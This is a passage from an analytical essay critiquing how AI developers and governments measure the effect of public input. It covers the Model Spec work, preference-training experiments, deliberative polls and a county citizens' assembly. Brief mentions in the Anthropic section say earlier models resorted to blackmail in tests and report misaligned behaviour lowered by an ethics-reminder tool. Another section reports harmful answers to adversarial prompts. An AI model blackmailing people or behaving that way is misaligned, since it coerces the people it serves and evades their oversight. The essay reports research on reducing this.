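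Both methods checked the proposals against the same people who had inspired them, which makes the proposals look better than they are. Suppose a company tests 20 rule changes, none of which brings its rules closer to public opinion. Each measured change in agreement still varies by chance, depending on the people and prompts sampled, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the 20 results are independent, the best of them will appear to raise agreement by about 1.9 points on average. With new people and prompts, its expected gain is zero. Some real proposals will be good, but choosing the highest scores still favors proposals that scored well partly by chance.

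To fix this, researchers can choose the rules using one set of answers and test them on another. The second set should come from new people responding to new prompts, because a rule can fit the quirks of the original people or prompts. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), for example, which trains models on the survey answers of 13 demographic groups, set aside 265 of its 1,330 questions for testing before preparing any group's data.

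OpenAI did not test its changes in this way, and its final wording moved further from the data. Staff kept editing the proposals during internal review and weighed risks that the participants had not considered, such as whether a more permissive rule could allow large-scale political manipulation. The company was less willing to change rules near the top of its hierarchy. These precautions are sensible but make it harder to tell whose judgement the adopted changes reflect.

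OpenAI acknowledges other limits of the study, including that it involved only English readers and did not check the final proposals with participants. Because staff chose the prompts, the public could not raise a problem that nobody at the company had thought of. Participants also judged each case in isolation, so they could rate erotica, for instance, without considering children's safety.

Five researchers at the company later ran a better test on a related product, reported in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). They made scoring guides from the criteria that the original participants had written or rated for each prompt, such as "cite evidence" or "avoid stereotypes". They then had 982 people (685 earlier participants and 297 new ones) rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. The researchers ran a separate study because the original participants had written their criteria after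 seeing the original answers.

The answer with the higher score won a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the result was similar for new and returning participants. The public's criteria therefore partly generalize to other people. But the prompts were not new, so the study doesn't show that general rules drawn from them would work on new prompts. It also didn't test the changes to the Model Spec.

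The design includes a control worth copying. For each prompt, a model rewrote the most popular original answer in two ways, once using the public's criteria and once aiming only for general helpfulness and clarity, with the same number of revisions. Comparing the two rewrites would show what the public's criteria add to ordinary editing. The 60% figure pools all pairs of answers, so it does not isolate that effect.

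### An idea from a conversation

In 2026 Anthropic began discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. They were chosen for their knowledge of ethics and character, so they are not a sample of the public, but most would count as non-experts on AI. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes an experiment that came out of one session with scholars who study neuroscience and the formation of character. Participants kept returning to how a mentor can act as an outside conscience when somebody is under pressure to do wrong.

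Anthropic's staff gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to call it just before taking consequential actions, often noting that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, rates of misaligned behaviour were "markedly lower" on several internal tests.

Anthropic gives no figures, and it is still working out how much of the improvement comes from the reminder and how much from stopping to reflect. Testing a tool that returns a neutral message, such as the time of day, would help separate the two effects. If that tool worked equally well, the content of the reminder would hardly matter.

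Even a large, well-measured effect would show only that the reminder is a good idea, not that talking to religious scholars produces better ideas than staff would have had in the same time. Anthropic's staff have had successful ideas of their own. For example, Anthropic has reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in tests where earlier models had resorted to blackmail, partly through the training described in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026).

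To compare ideas from the dialogues with ideas from its own staff, the company could collect both over the same months, put the same engineering effort into each idea, and run the same tests on all of them. It would have to report the failures too. It would also need to sort the ideas by source carefully, because in this case the scholars supplied the account of mentors and the staff thought of the tool.

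### Experiments with stronger controls

Several newer experiments compare models trained on the preferences of different groups, and some repeat the comparison on several base models. The best replicated is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025). Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts related to gender, then trained models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They repeated each comparison on seven base models and pooled the results, so no single training run could determine the outcome.

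Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than models trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. But several technical choices affected toxicity more than the choice of raters did.

| Choice | Further reduction in toxicity, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 3.5 |
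| A five-point rating scale instead of a two-way choice | 4.4 |
| Keeping every rating instead of the majority's | 8.4 |
| One training algorithm (DPO) instead of another (GRPO) | 13.9 |

A company could recruit a perfectly representative panel and still lose much of the panel's influence by reducing its answers to majority votes. In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored toxicity and emotional awareness, and it agreed with human experts in 85% of cases. Since the human raters disagreed about what counts as toxic, another judge might have favoured a different group. The experiment is stronger evidence that the choice of raters matters than that any group's ratings make a better model.

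A second experiment tested whether a representative panel gives better results than a self-selected crowd. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries rate chatbot answers. They drew a panel of 145 raters by the kind of lottery used for citizens' assemblies, with quotas to match the US population on seven characteristics. They compared models trained on this panel's ratings with models trained on all 1,394 raters, on the same raters with extra weight for under-represented people, and on a US sample that came with the dataset. All the trained models received the same number of updates. An AI judge then ranked their answers to 3,000 questions based on the 75 public principles from the 2023 experiment.

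| Training data | Rank | Raters | Preference pairs | Average uses of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel drawn by lottery | 1 | 145 | 5,737 | 20 |
| US sample | 2 | 230 | 9,541 | 12 |
| All raters, reweighted | 3 | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |
| All raters, unweighted | 4 | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |

The panel's model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 60.2% to 63.4%), and the ranking was the same for three model sizes. Sana and colleagues conclude that enforcing representativeness brings a model closer to the values of a representative public.

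Repetition of the training data may also explain the results (see the last column of the table). All the models received the same number of updates, so smaller datasets were repeated more often, and the two models whose data was repeated most came first and second. Sana and colleagues partly checked for this by training those two for fewer steps, so that their internal values changed about as much as the other models' did. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. No condition used a panel of 145 raters drawn without quotas, which would separate the effect of representativeness from that of a small dataset.

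The reweighted model is a cleaner test because it used the same data as the unweighted one and its training objective equals the average objective of all the panels the lottery could have drawn. If representativeness explained the panel's success, reweighting should have worked about as well, but the reweighted model beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time. Most of the panel's advantage probably came from something else, such as repetition or a lucky draw. The researchers trained on only one panel, and the confidence intervals would not reveal a lucky draw because they cover variation between test questions. The panel's model also matched American principles better than the model trained on the US sample, which is odd because only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part from the United States.

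Because the yardstick is the 75 principles, the result concerns representation and not whether users are better off.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on the bias result from 2023. The researchers derived two lists of ten principles from human input, one using only which answers people had preferred and the other also using people's reasons and their general statements about how AI should behave. Of 51 people who read both lists, 41 personally preferred the second. The researchers then trained a model on each list. The two models scored almost the same on knowledge (62.1% and 62.4%) and on social bias, so training a model on principles that people clearly prefer doesn't necessarily lower its bias.

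The models did differ on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers themselves coded 37% of the first model's responses as containing harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 11% of the second's. This experiment also had only one model per text, but the 26-point gap is much larger than any in the 2023 results. Models with equal benchmark scores may still behave differently. Because both lists came from human input, the comparison doesn't show how a list written by a developer's staff would have done.

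Larger collections of public preferences are now available for such experiments. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences vary much more than current models' answers. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) built a training dataset from a values survey with nationally representative samples. These collections make it easier to decide whose preferences to use. A developer that trains on them will still need a control model trained on an equal number of preferences from its own staff, and will need to repeat the training of both models several times.

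## Surveys before and after public deliberation about AI

The training experiments used people's existing preferences, though many participants had probably never considered how long a chatbot should remember them. A deliberative poll is meant to show what people would think after hearing the arguments. James Fishkin began developing the method in the late 1980s to improve on ordinary polls, and he ran the first deliberative poll in the United Kingdom in 1994 (Colorado Politics, 2026). His lab at Stanford now runs deliberative polls about AI, several of them with Meta.

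### What happens in a deliberative poll

A polling firm surveys a sample of the public and invites some of them to a deliberation event. Those who come receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, then discuss the proposals by video in groups of about ten. On Stanford's platform, software moderates the discussion. It gives each speaker 45 seconds at a time, prompts people who have been silent, and moves the group to the next proposal. Each group also drafts questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants answer the original survey again, rating each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

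The difference between the two surveys has several possible causes:

change among participants = effect of the event + effect of answering the survey twice + effect of anything else that happened in between.

A control group answers both surveys but does not attend the event, so any change in its answers has other causes. Subtracting that change from the participants' change leaves the effect of the event. This is difference-in-differences again, applied to people instead of cities, and it needs the same assumption of parallel trends.

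The event combines reading, discussion and listening to experts, so surveys before and after it can't show which of these changed people's views. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites experiments by Farrar and colleagues in 2010 and Sandefur and colleagues in 2022 that tried to separate their effects. The Meta forums compared the whole weekend with no intervention, so their results don't show whether a good leaflet alone would have had much the same effect.

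### What the control group revealed in 2023

In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States deliberated about how chatbots should behave, and another 1,108 served as controls. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab recruited each country's sample separately and treats the forum as four independent deliberations. The table shows the participants' change minus the controls' change for four of the 36 proposals the lab compared. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

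| A chatbot should be able to… | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use past conversations without telling the user | −1.15† | −0.46 | −0.49† | −0.60† |
| use past conversations if it tells the user | +0.05 | −0.39 | +0.90† | 0.00 |
| use them if it tells the user, who can delete the history | +0.57† | +0.33 | +0.99† | +0.51† |
| help with a relationship without the other person knowing | −0.73† | +0.45† | +0.27 | −0.27 |

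Of the 144 comparisons, 30 were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about seven, so deliberation did change some opinions. The evidence is much weaker for the United States, where only four of the 36 comparisons were significant. If the tests were independent and the event had no effect, four or more would be significant about 10% of the time.

The American control group's views also changed significantly on four proposals, although its members answered the survey twice without deliberating. Their support for letting an assistant say things that some people find offensive fell by 0.58 points. Without a control group, a fall of that size among the participants would have looked like a result of deliberation.

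### Who came and who stayed away

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the Meta forums, reports that the organisers randomly assigned people to the treatment and control groups. For the treatment group, this decided only who was invited. Of the 3,974 people invited in 2023, 38.9% took part, while 73.8% of the 1,502 assigned to the control group completed both surveys. The lab sent the second survey only to invitees who had attended. It therefore compared people willing to give up a weekend with people willing to complete two surveys, and random assignment doesn't make those two groups alike.

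In Germany, participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event, when about two would be expected by chance. The largest German effect, about one point, concerned whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country. Participants rose from 5.3 to 5.8, while controls fell from 6.0 to 5.5. The groups ended only 0.3 points apart, so most of the measured effect depends on the gap at the start. If part of that gap was chance, the groups would have moved closer together even without deliberation.

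The usual remedy is to send the second survey to everyone invited, including those who never came. Suppose all the invitees together moved 0.2 points more than all the controls. If 40% of them attended, and the invitation by itself changed nobody's mind, the event moved the people who attended by

0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 points.

This works only if most of the absentees answer, and people who skipped a paid event may well skip the survey too. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a deliberation in which only 271 of the 570 people in the two groups completed the final survey.

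Self-selection also begins before the invitation, because the 2023 sample came from panels that people join voluntarily. About a third of the 16,344 people interviewed were interested in taking part. At a turnout of 39%, only about 13% of those interviewed would have come even if the lab had invited everyone who was interested. The lab weighted its results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and says that they generalise to each country's population, but weighting can't correct for an interest in AI that the population doesn't share. This is a concern because OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that some of the ten funded teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more supportive of how models behave.

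### Three deliberations in late 2025

In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held an industry-wide forum on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The 503 participants came from the United States and India. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Neither announcement gives a percentage or mentions a control group, so readers can't judge how far opinion moved or why.

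The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) has published figures for the 319 American participants in another forum held that month, on AI glasses and other wearable devices.

| Proposal about AI glasses | Support before | Support after | No opinion before | No opinion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I should control when they process and capture what is around me | 72.5% | 85.5% | 10.0% | 1.9% |
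| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use them there | 62.7% | 80.4% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| There should be no rules for using them in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| They should always be processing and decide for themselves what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% | 13.3% | 3.9% |

Some of these shifts come from people who had no opinion at first. In the first row, support rose by 13 points while the share without an opinion fell by eight, so up to eight points of the increase may have come from people forming an opinion rather than changing one.

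This forum did have a control group, whose members answered both surveys, but the report compares the two groups only before the event. They differed significantly on just two proposals then, which suggests that they started with similar opinions. The lab should also publish a comparison of how opinion changed in each group, because without it the table can't show how much of the change during the forum was caused by the forum itself.

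A month earlier, the lab held a deliberation about regulation rather than a product. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, participants considered proposals from Colorado's law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. There were 202 participants and 273 controls from across the United States, and 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado. The project page reports that the lab compared the results against the control groups, but doesn't explain how the lab assigned people to them.

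The Colorado groups are too small to detect most plausible effects. If individual ratings typically change by about three points between surveys, as the 2023 results suggest, the 95% confidence interval for the effect extends on either side by about

2 × 3 × √(1/52 + 1/67) ≈ 1.1 points.

Only two of the 144 effects measured in 2023 were larger than one point. The national groups are better, with a margin of about half a point.

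### Would people give the same answers again?

Many of OpenAI's grant teams found that public opinion changed often, even from one day to the next. This might mean people changed their minds, different people answered on different days, or the answers were partly guesswork. A test-retest check helps distinguish these explanations by asking the same people the same question twice, with nothing organised in between. The Meta forums did this with their control groups.

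Goyal and colleagues measured how well people kept their places relative to one another. They compared every pair of respondents and calculated

τ = share of pairs that kept their order − share of pairs that swapped.

If everyone keeps the same rank, τ is 1, and if the second answers are random, it is about 0. For a typical question in 2023, τ was 0.385 among the controls, so 31% of pairs of people swapped places without any deliberation. Among participants, τ was 0.327, so about 34% swapped. At a larger forum about the metaverse in 2022, 35% of pairs swapped among the controls and 38% among participants. Some of these swaps involve people who gave equal ratings in one of the surveys. Deliberation increased the reshuffling on more than nine questions in ten, but most of the reshuffling would have happened without it.

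So one person's rating is a poor guide to their next one. Averages are steadier because individual fluctuations largely cancel out. The American control group's average rating moved by less than 0.3 points on 30 of the 36 proposals. A company can reasonably use the average of a few hundred people, but should be wary of designing for any one person's stated preferences.

Whether a second panel would reach the same conclusions also depends on how participants are divided into small groups. Goyal and colleagues linked the discussions of 116 small groups in a 2021 American deliberation to the groups' survey answers. They rated each statement 0 (opposed), 1 (neutral) or 2 (supportive). A group whose statements averaged half a point more supportive moved about 0.8 points further towards agreement on the ten-point survey scale. Participants who never spoke on the subject moved in the same direction,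 and the link was stronger when speakers backed up their views with examples. These are correlations, and people may have spoken in favour of a proposal because the briefing had already persuaded them.

If people in a room influence one another, 400 participants provide less information than 400 separate interviews. The effective sample size is the number of participants divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation between changes in the answers of people in the same group. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 400 participants provide about as much information as 210 independent ones. The significance tests in the Stanford reports treat participants as independent, so some of the marginal results may be weaker than they look. Reshuffling the groups between sessions would reduce the problem.

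Repeating the event with the same briefing would not reveal a slant in it, because it would sway both panels the same way. The lab has outside advisers vet its materials, and the moderating software has no opinion on smart glasses. Even so, 20% of the American participants in the wearables forum agreed that the platform had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. Researchers could check for slant by having two sets of advisers each write a briefing and assigning the briefings at random.

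The existing forums partly show whether results repeat. In 2023, all four panels moved against letting chatbots use past conversations secretly and towards allowing it with notice and a way to delete the history. User control was popular again in 2024, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, and at both forums in November 2025. That is fairly good evidence that the preference is real, though the same lab ran every event. On undisclosed AI help with relationships, however, the estimated effect was negative in Brazil and positive in Germany. Participants' average rating fell in both countries, but in Germany the control group's rating fell further. Running two panels in the same country would show how much such estimates vary between panels.

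### How long the effects last

The participants in the Meta forums answered the second survey after the final session, when the arguments were fresh, so the results don't show what they thought six months later. Participants in a public process can become dissatisfied with it over time, as many did in Talpin's Italian meetings, and a survey on the closing day would record them as satisfied. The lab has planned calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them what became of their input. It could use the same contact list to repeat the survey, and the controls could answer it too.

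Taking part in deliberation has some short-term effects on attitudes. Two of OpenAI's teams found that it made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. Its effect on disagreement is less predictable. A 2023 review by Caluwaerts and colleagues of 80 papers, cited by Goyal and colleagues, found about as many studies in which deliberation increased polarisation as studies in which it reduced it. In the metaverse forum, opinions grew more spread out on 39% of the questions among participants, but on only 3% among the controls.

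Effects on the wider public are harder to find, because almost nobody attends these events. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests that media coverage, and advocates who repeat the participants' reasons, could spread the results more widely. Testing this would require a survey of people who had read or heard about a forum.

Public opinion has also changed independently of the forums. Before deliberating in 2023, 49.8% of the American participants thought that AI had a positive impact on their lives. In 2025, the figure was 38.2% before deliberation and only 47.2% after it. (The lab's report puts the fall between the two post-deliberation figures at 9.7 points, but they differ by 7.2. It also attributes the 2025 figures to the wearables forum in one place and to the industry-wide forum in another.) The fall of almost 12 points between the two starting figures is larger than the apparent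 effect of either event. Meta says that the 2023 forum can provide "lasting direction" for its products, but this seems doubtful because most people had barely used a chatbot when the opinions were collected.

### What an ordinary poll would have missed

The strongest evidence for deliberative polls is that they help people form opinions on subjects they haven't thought about. In 2023 the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants, but only from 8.3% to 8.2% among controls. In an ordinary poll, people who haven't thought about a subject either give no opinion or feel pushed to guess.

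Deliberation can also show which details matter to people. Before the 2023 event, American participants rated chatbot memory 1.9 points higher if the user was told about it and could delete the history than if the chatbot used it secretly. Afterwards the gap was about 3.4 points, compared with 2.7 among the controls in the second survey. A designer who saw only an ordinary poll would have underestimated how much notice and deletion matter to people who have thought about them.

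On the broader questions, an ordinary poll would often have been enough to identify the most popular option. The wearables survey contained six sets of competing options about what the glasses should capture and who should decide. In every set, the option with the most support before deliberation also had the most support afterwards.

It's also unclear how well informed participants were after deliberating. The share of wearables participants who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. The second question may have been confusing, since so few people got it right. Still, participants would have needed to know the answer to weigh what data to share with AI companies, as they had been asked to do.

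A company must also decide whether to follow the people who deliberated or its users, nearly all of whom have not. Some users will dislike a product designed for the views they would have held after a weekend of briefings. Fishkin's method is most useful where those views reflect people's interests better than their first reactions do, as with risks that users notice only after something goes wrong.

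### Did the technology get better?

When the lab announced the results of the industry-wide forum, Fishkin said that "we're not just building better technology" but also building trust. But the forum measured opinions about agents and didn't compare an agent designed with the public's advice to one designed without it. A change in participants' opinions shows only that they reconsidered. The company statements in the announcement don't describe any product changes. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that the public's views underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which she said the company was already focusing on.

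Meta has given more detail than its partners. Its pages on the individual forums and its programme overview list the following effects.

| Forum | What Meta says came of it |
|---|---|
| Metaverse, 2022 | A "direct role" in adding mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection, to the tools for creators in its virtual worlds |
| Generative AI, 2023 | Guided features such as user notifications, informed its strategy on chatbot memory, and helped a team choose a more neutral default for agents |
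| AI agents, 2024 | No product change named |
| Industry-wide, 2025 | No product change named |
| Wearables, 2025 | Product teams "receive briefings" |

Mute assist is the clearest case, because Meta names the feature and says the forum played a direct part in it. Meta doesn't say whether the feature reduced harassment, so this is evidence that Meta used the forum's input, but not yet that the product improved.

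The claim about memory is weaker. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know about it. Average ratings after deliberation ranged from about 7.0 to 7.8 out of 10, which is solid but not overwhelming support. American controls rated the idea at 7.3, slightly higher than the participants did, so Meta would have got the same advice from a normal survey. The company also had its own reasons to build the feature. It began rolling out memory for its assistant at the end of 2024, and Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) presents this as a step towards one of the most personalised assistants ever made. To show that the forum made a difference, Meta would have to publish what its designers had planned before October 2023.

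The choice of a neutral default would be a good case to follow up. Participants in five other countries at the 2024 forum favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Meta could have kept the default, varied it by country or changed it everywhere, and any of these might be defensible. If Meta explained its choice, readers could see how it weighs one panel against another.

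In the same announcement, Meta promised to disclose more about how it acts on the results. By June 2026, Meta had added the wearables forum to its overview page, but mute assist was still the only feature named there.

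## Tracing public input into AI policy

A developer can train a second model without the public's advice for comparison, but a county council passes only one AI policy. To judge whether the public influenced that policy, a researcher has to reconstruct how officials came to write it, a method political scientists call process tracing.

In spring 2026, Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held a civic assembly, another name for a citizens' assembly, on how the county government should use AI. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, 40 residents chosen by lottery began work on the weekend of May 2. The assembly approved 35 recommendations, including that county staff should disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails. If the county adopts that rule next year, researchers would still need to find out whether it did so because of the assembly.

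### Why a match is weak evidence

A researcher can start by comparing the public's recommendations with the government's earlier drafts and the final policy, marking what changed between drafts. The researcher then dates each change, because a recommendation cannot have caused a change that officials had already made.

Interviews help to explain why the text changed. The researcher should ask officials what they were planning, and who was pressing them, before mentioning the assembly. Officials like to say that they listened, and memories are unreliable, so the researcher should check their accounts against emails and minutes. The researcher should also list everyone else who wanted the same measure, such as unions, software vendors and state auditors, because a change that nobody else was seeking is the best evidence of the assembly's influence.

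Suppose Snohomish County's IT department had circulated a draft containing the disclosure rule in January. The assembly recommends the rule in June, and the council adopts it in October. The county could truthfully announce that it had done what residents asked, although it would have adopted the rule without them.

How much a match should change our minds depends on how likely it was anyway:

strength of evidence = probability of a match if the assembly had influence / probability of a match if it had none.

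Suppose a council that listens to the assembly is certain to adopt the rule, and eight in ten councils would adopt it without an assembly. Adoption is then 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as likely if the council listened, which would raise someone's estimate that the assembly had influence from 50% to about 56%. If only one council in 50 would have adopted the rule without an assembly, the ratio is 50 and the estimate rises to 98%. Unusual details are therefore better evidence of influence than popular principles. One group in the assembly proposed that the county stop using any AI system that an audit finds to be wrong more than 15% of the time, while others preferred a limit nearer 5%. If a figure like that appeared in a county ordinance, the assembly would be the likely source.

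Policies in other Washington State counties suggest how much Snohomish County might have done without its assembly. Whatcom County's *Policy for Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) took effect five months before the assembly first met. MRSC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments* lists policies from Benton County in 2025 and Cowlitz County in 2026. Kitsap County's commissioners reviewed a preliminary policy in late May, according to Bainbridge Review's *Preliminary AI policy reviewed by Kitsap County Commissioners* (2026). The organisers believe Snohomish's assembly was the first on AI, so these counties presumably acted without one. Snohomish would probably have written some AI policy too, so only the policy's contents can show whether the assembly influenced it.

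### What Snohomish County has done so far

The council agreed in advance to receive the recommendations and respond to them, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. The editorial board of the local newspaper, The Herald, expected the response to say which proposals the council would implement and why (*Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, 2026). Assembly members were due to present their report on July 8. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, reported the council's recognition of their work a few days later.

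Despite this recognition, news coverage up to early December appears to contain no council ruling on any individual recommendation, although the council's own records may hold more. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* said that a public discussion on November 2 would cover what the assembly had recommended and what had made the process possible, but it mentioned no measure that the council had adopted. Two council members were among the speakers. One of them, Jared Mead, had said in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) that the council probably couldn't adopt everything but that he would be disappointed if it filed the report away.

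The number of participants needs checking. New America gives it as 40, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) and Sanford give 29. If 40 people started and 29 finished, more than a quarter dropped out, and those who stayed may have held different views from those who left. The number also affects the results, because each recommendation needed 80% support. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees rather than to replace whole departments got 79%. If 29 people voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the 24 required.

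The order of events is also easy to get wrong. The organiser, Jillian Youngblood, told Sanford that press reports about city officials using ChatGPT had "kicked off" the assembly on this subject. But according to the Herald, the council voted 3–1 for an assembly on AI in July 2025, and the press reports appeared in late August. The council may have chosen the assembly's subject after the vote, although the Herald's account suggests it had already chosen AI.

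A later evaluator could make a more serious mistake by crediting the assembly with the council's pause on data centres. Some members felt that the facilitators had brushed aside their environmental concerns, so they wrote their own recommendations, which the facilitators agreed to attach to the report as an appendix. In late June, about two weeks before the report was due to be presented, the council paused data centre development for at least six months (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). The assembly could still have influenced the council, since Mead had come to watch the final vote and may have heard what members wanted. But opposition to data centres was widespread in the United States by then, so the council had other reasons to act.

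### What to record now

Some of the evidence about Snohomish will soon be hard to recover, as staff leave and officials get used to telling the story in one particular way. The county, or an outside researcher using public records requests, should collect:

- Every proposal the assembly voted on, with its exact share of the vote, including those that failed and the environmental appendix.
- The county's AI plans as they stood before May 2, including draft policies, budgets and contracts under negotiation.
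- The council's decision on each recommendation, with its date and reasons.
- Each draft of any resulting ordinance, with the name of whoever proposed each change.
- Requests for the same measures from other groups, and similar rules in other counties.
- Interviews with council members and IT staff, held before the council decides.
- Money and staff for carrying out whatever the council adopts.

The plans matter most, because nobody presented them to the assembly. Nate Nehring, the other council member behind the project, had suggested sending people from the IT department, but the county executive kept staff away to protect the independence of the process. Staff therefore could not steer members towards measures they had already planned, and members wrote policy without hearing from the people who would apply it.

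Publishing the votes would allow a rough test of whether the assembly's approval influences the council. Recommendations that won 24 or 25 of 29 votes were hardly more popular than those that won 22 or 23, but only the first group passed. If the council adopts far more of the first group than of the second, formal approval probably made a difference. Each group may contain only a handful of recommendations, so the result would be suggestive at best.

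According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, FIDE North America will evaluate the assembly and also advised on its design. It therefore has a stake in finding that the design worked. The evaluation is also about the process, so someone else may have to track what the council does with the recommendations.

### Consultations in three countries

Governments more often consult the public by publishing a document and inviting comments. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, October 2025) compares three such consultations on AI. For each, it examines the call for comments, the background material, the published responses and whatever the government released afterwards.

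| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models whose weights anyone can download | Draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Discussion paper on responsible AI |
| Open for comments | Feb 20 to Mar 27, 2024 | Jan 29 to Feb 6, 2024 | Jun 1 to Aug 4, 2023 |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510, of which 447 public |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academia (58%) | Individuals (36%) |
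| Government's next document | Report, July 2024 | Final roadmap, Feb 12, 2024 | Interim response, Jan 17, 2024 |

Aaronson and Moreno sorted respondents by how they described themselves. They then placed each government on a scale of public participation that runs from informing people to letting them decide, with added steps for acknowledging and responding to comments. All three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but Aaronson and Moreno judged that none was responsive.

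Very few people took part. There was about one response for every 50,000 Australians, one for every 700,000 Colombians and one for every million Americans. The American notice contained nine questions and 52 sub-questions, which would put off most people who don't work on AI policy. The breakdowns are hard to compare between countries because the Colombian form asked people which sector they worked in. A professor writing on her own behalf would count as academia there but might count as an individual in the United States. Some of the Australian figures in the article's text also contradict its table. A consultation with low turnout is unrepresentative, but it can still have an effect, since a single good comment can change a policy.

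The American official in charge said his agency had "listened to concerns" but did not say what they were, and the agency's report doesn't show what the comments changed. Colombia's ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had incorporated relevant contributions. But it published the final roadmap six days after comments closed, with the draft's structure and content intact and no changes marked.

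These findings support a narrower conclusion than the article's subtitle, that policymakers "are not really listening", because a government may have changed something without showing what it changed. Colombia is the easiest case to settle because a draft existed before the public commented. Anyone with the draft and final versions could list every difference and search the 73 responses for its source. The American agency asked questions instead of publishing a draft, so there is no earlier text to compare with its report.

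### Australia's documented response

Australia left the best record of how it responded to public input. The government's interim response summarised the public's comments and linked their concerns to measures. Aaronson and Moreno report that submissions had called for specialised oversight, and that the government set up a temporary expert group to help design safeguards for AI. The government also undertook to explore a permanent advisory body. The expert group worked until September 30, 2024. This account fits poorly with their conclusion that no government changed its policies in response to comments, and with a scale that gives Australia the same marks as the other two governments.

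Still, the link between the submissions and the expert group comes from the government's own account, which doesn't show whether officials already meant to appoint such a group, as governments commonly do when facing a technical subject. While the consultation was open, a royal commission also reported on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government had unlawfully used automated calculations to demand repayment of welfare benefits. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have encouraged people to comment. It could equally have pushed ministers towards stronger safeguards, whatever the comments said.

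If the consultation did influence policy, that influence may not have come from the public. Aaronson and Moreno name three of the submissions that the government responded to, from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual. Another 64 people attended roundtables with ministers, but the government didn't release their names. The anonymous submission is the one to follow up. If it asked for something that no company or association had requested, and the government then did it, that would be good evidence that an ordinary member of the public had changed national policy.

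### The argument that paperwork absorbs dissent

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, October 2026) offers a theory of why public input often changes little. Pandey and Saxena analysed 22 documents about three American cases. They coded how each document represents the public's voice, what words it uses for public input and for official decisions, where in the document the public appears, and what it leaves out. Both researchers coded all 22 documents and settled their differences by discussion. They did no interviews and report no statistics on how often they agreed.

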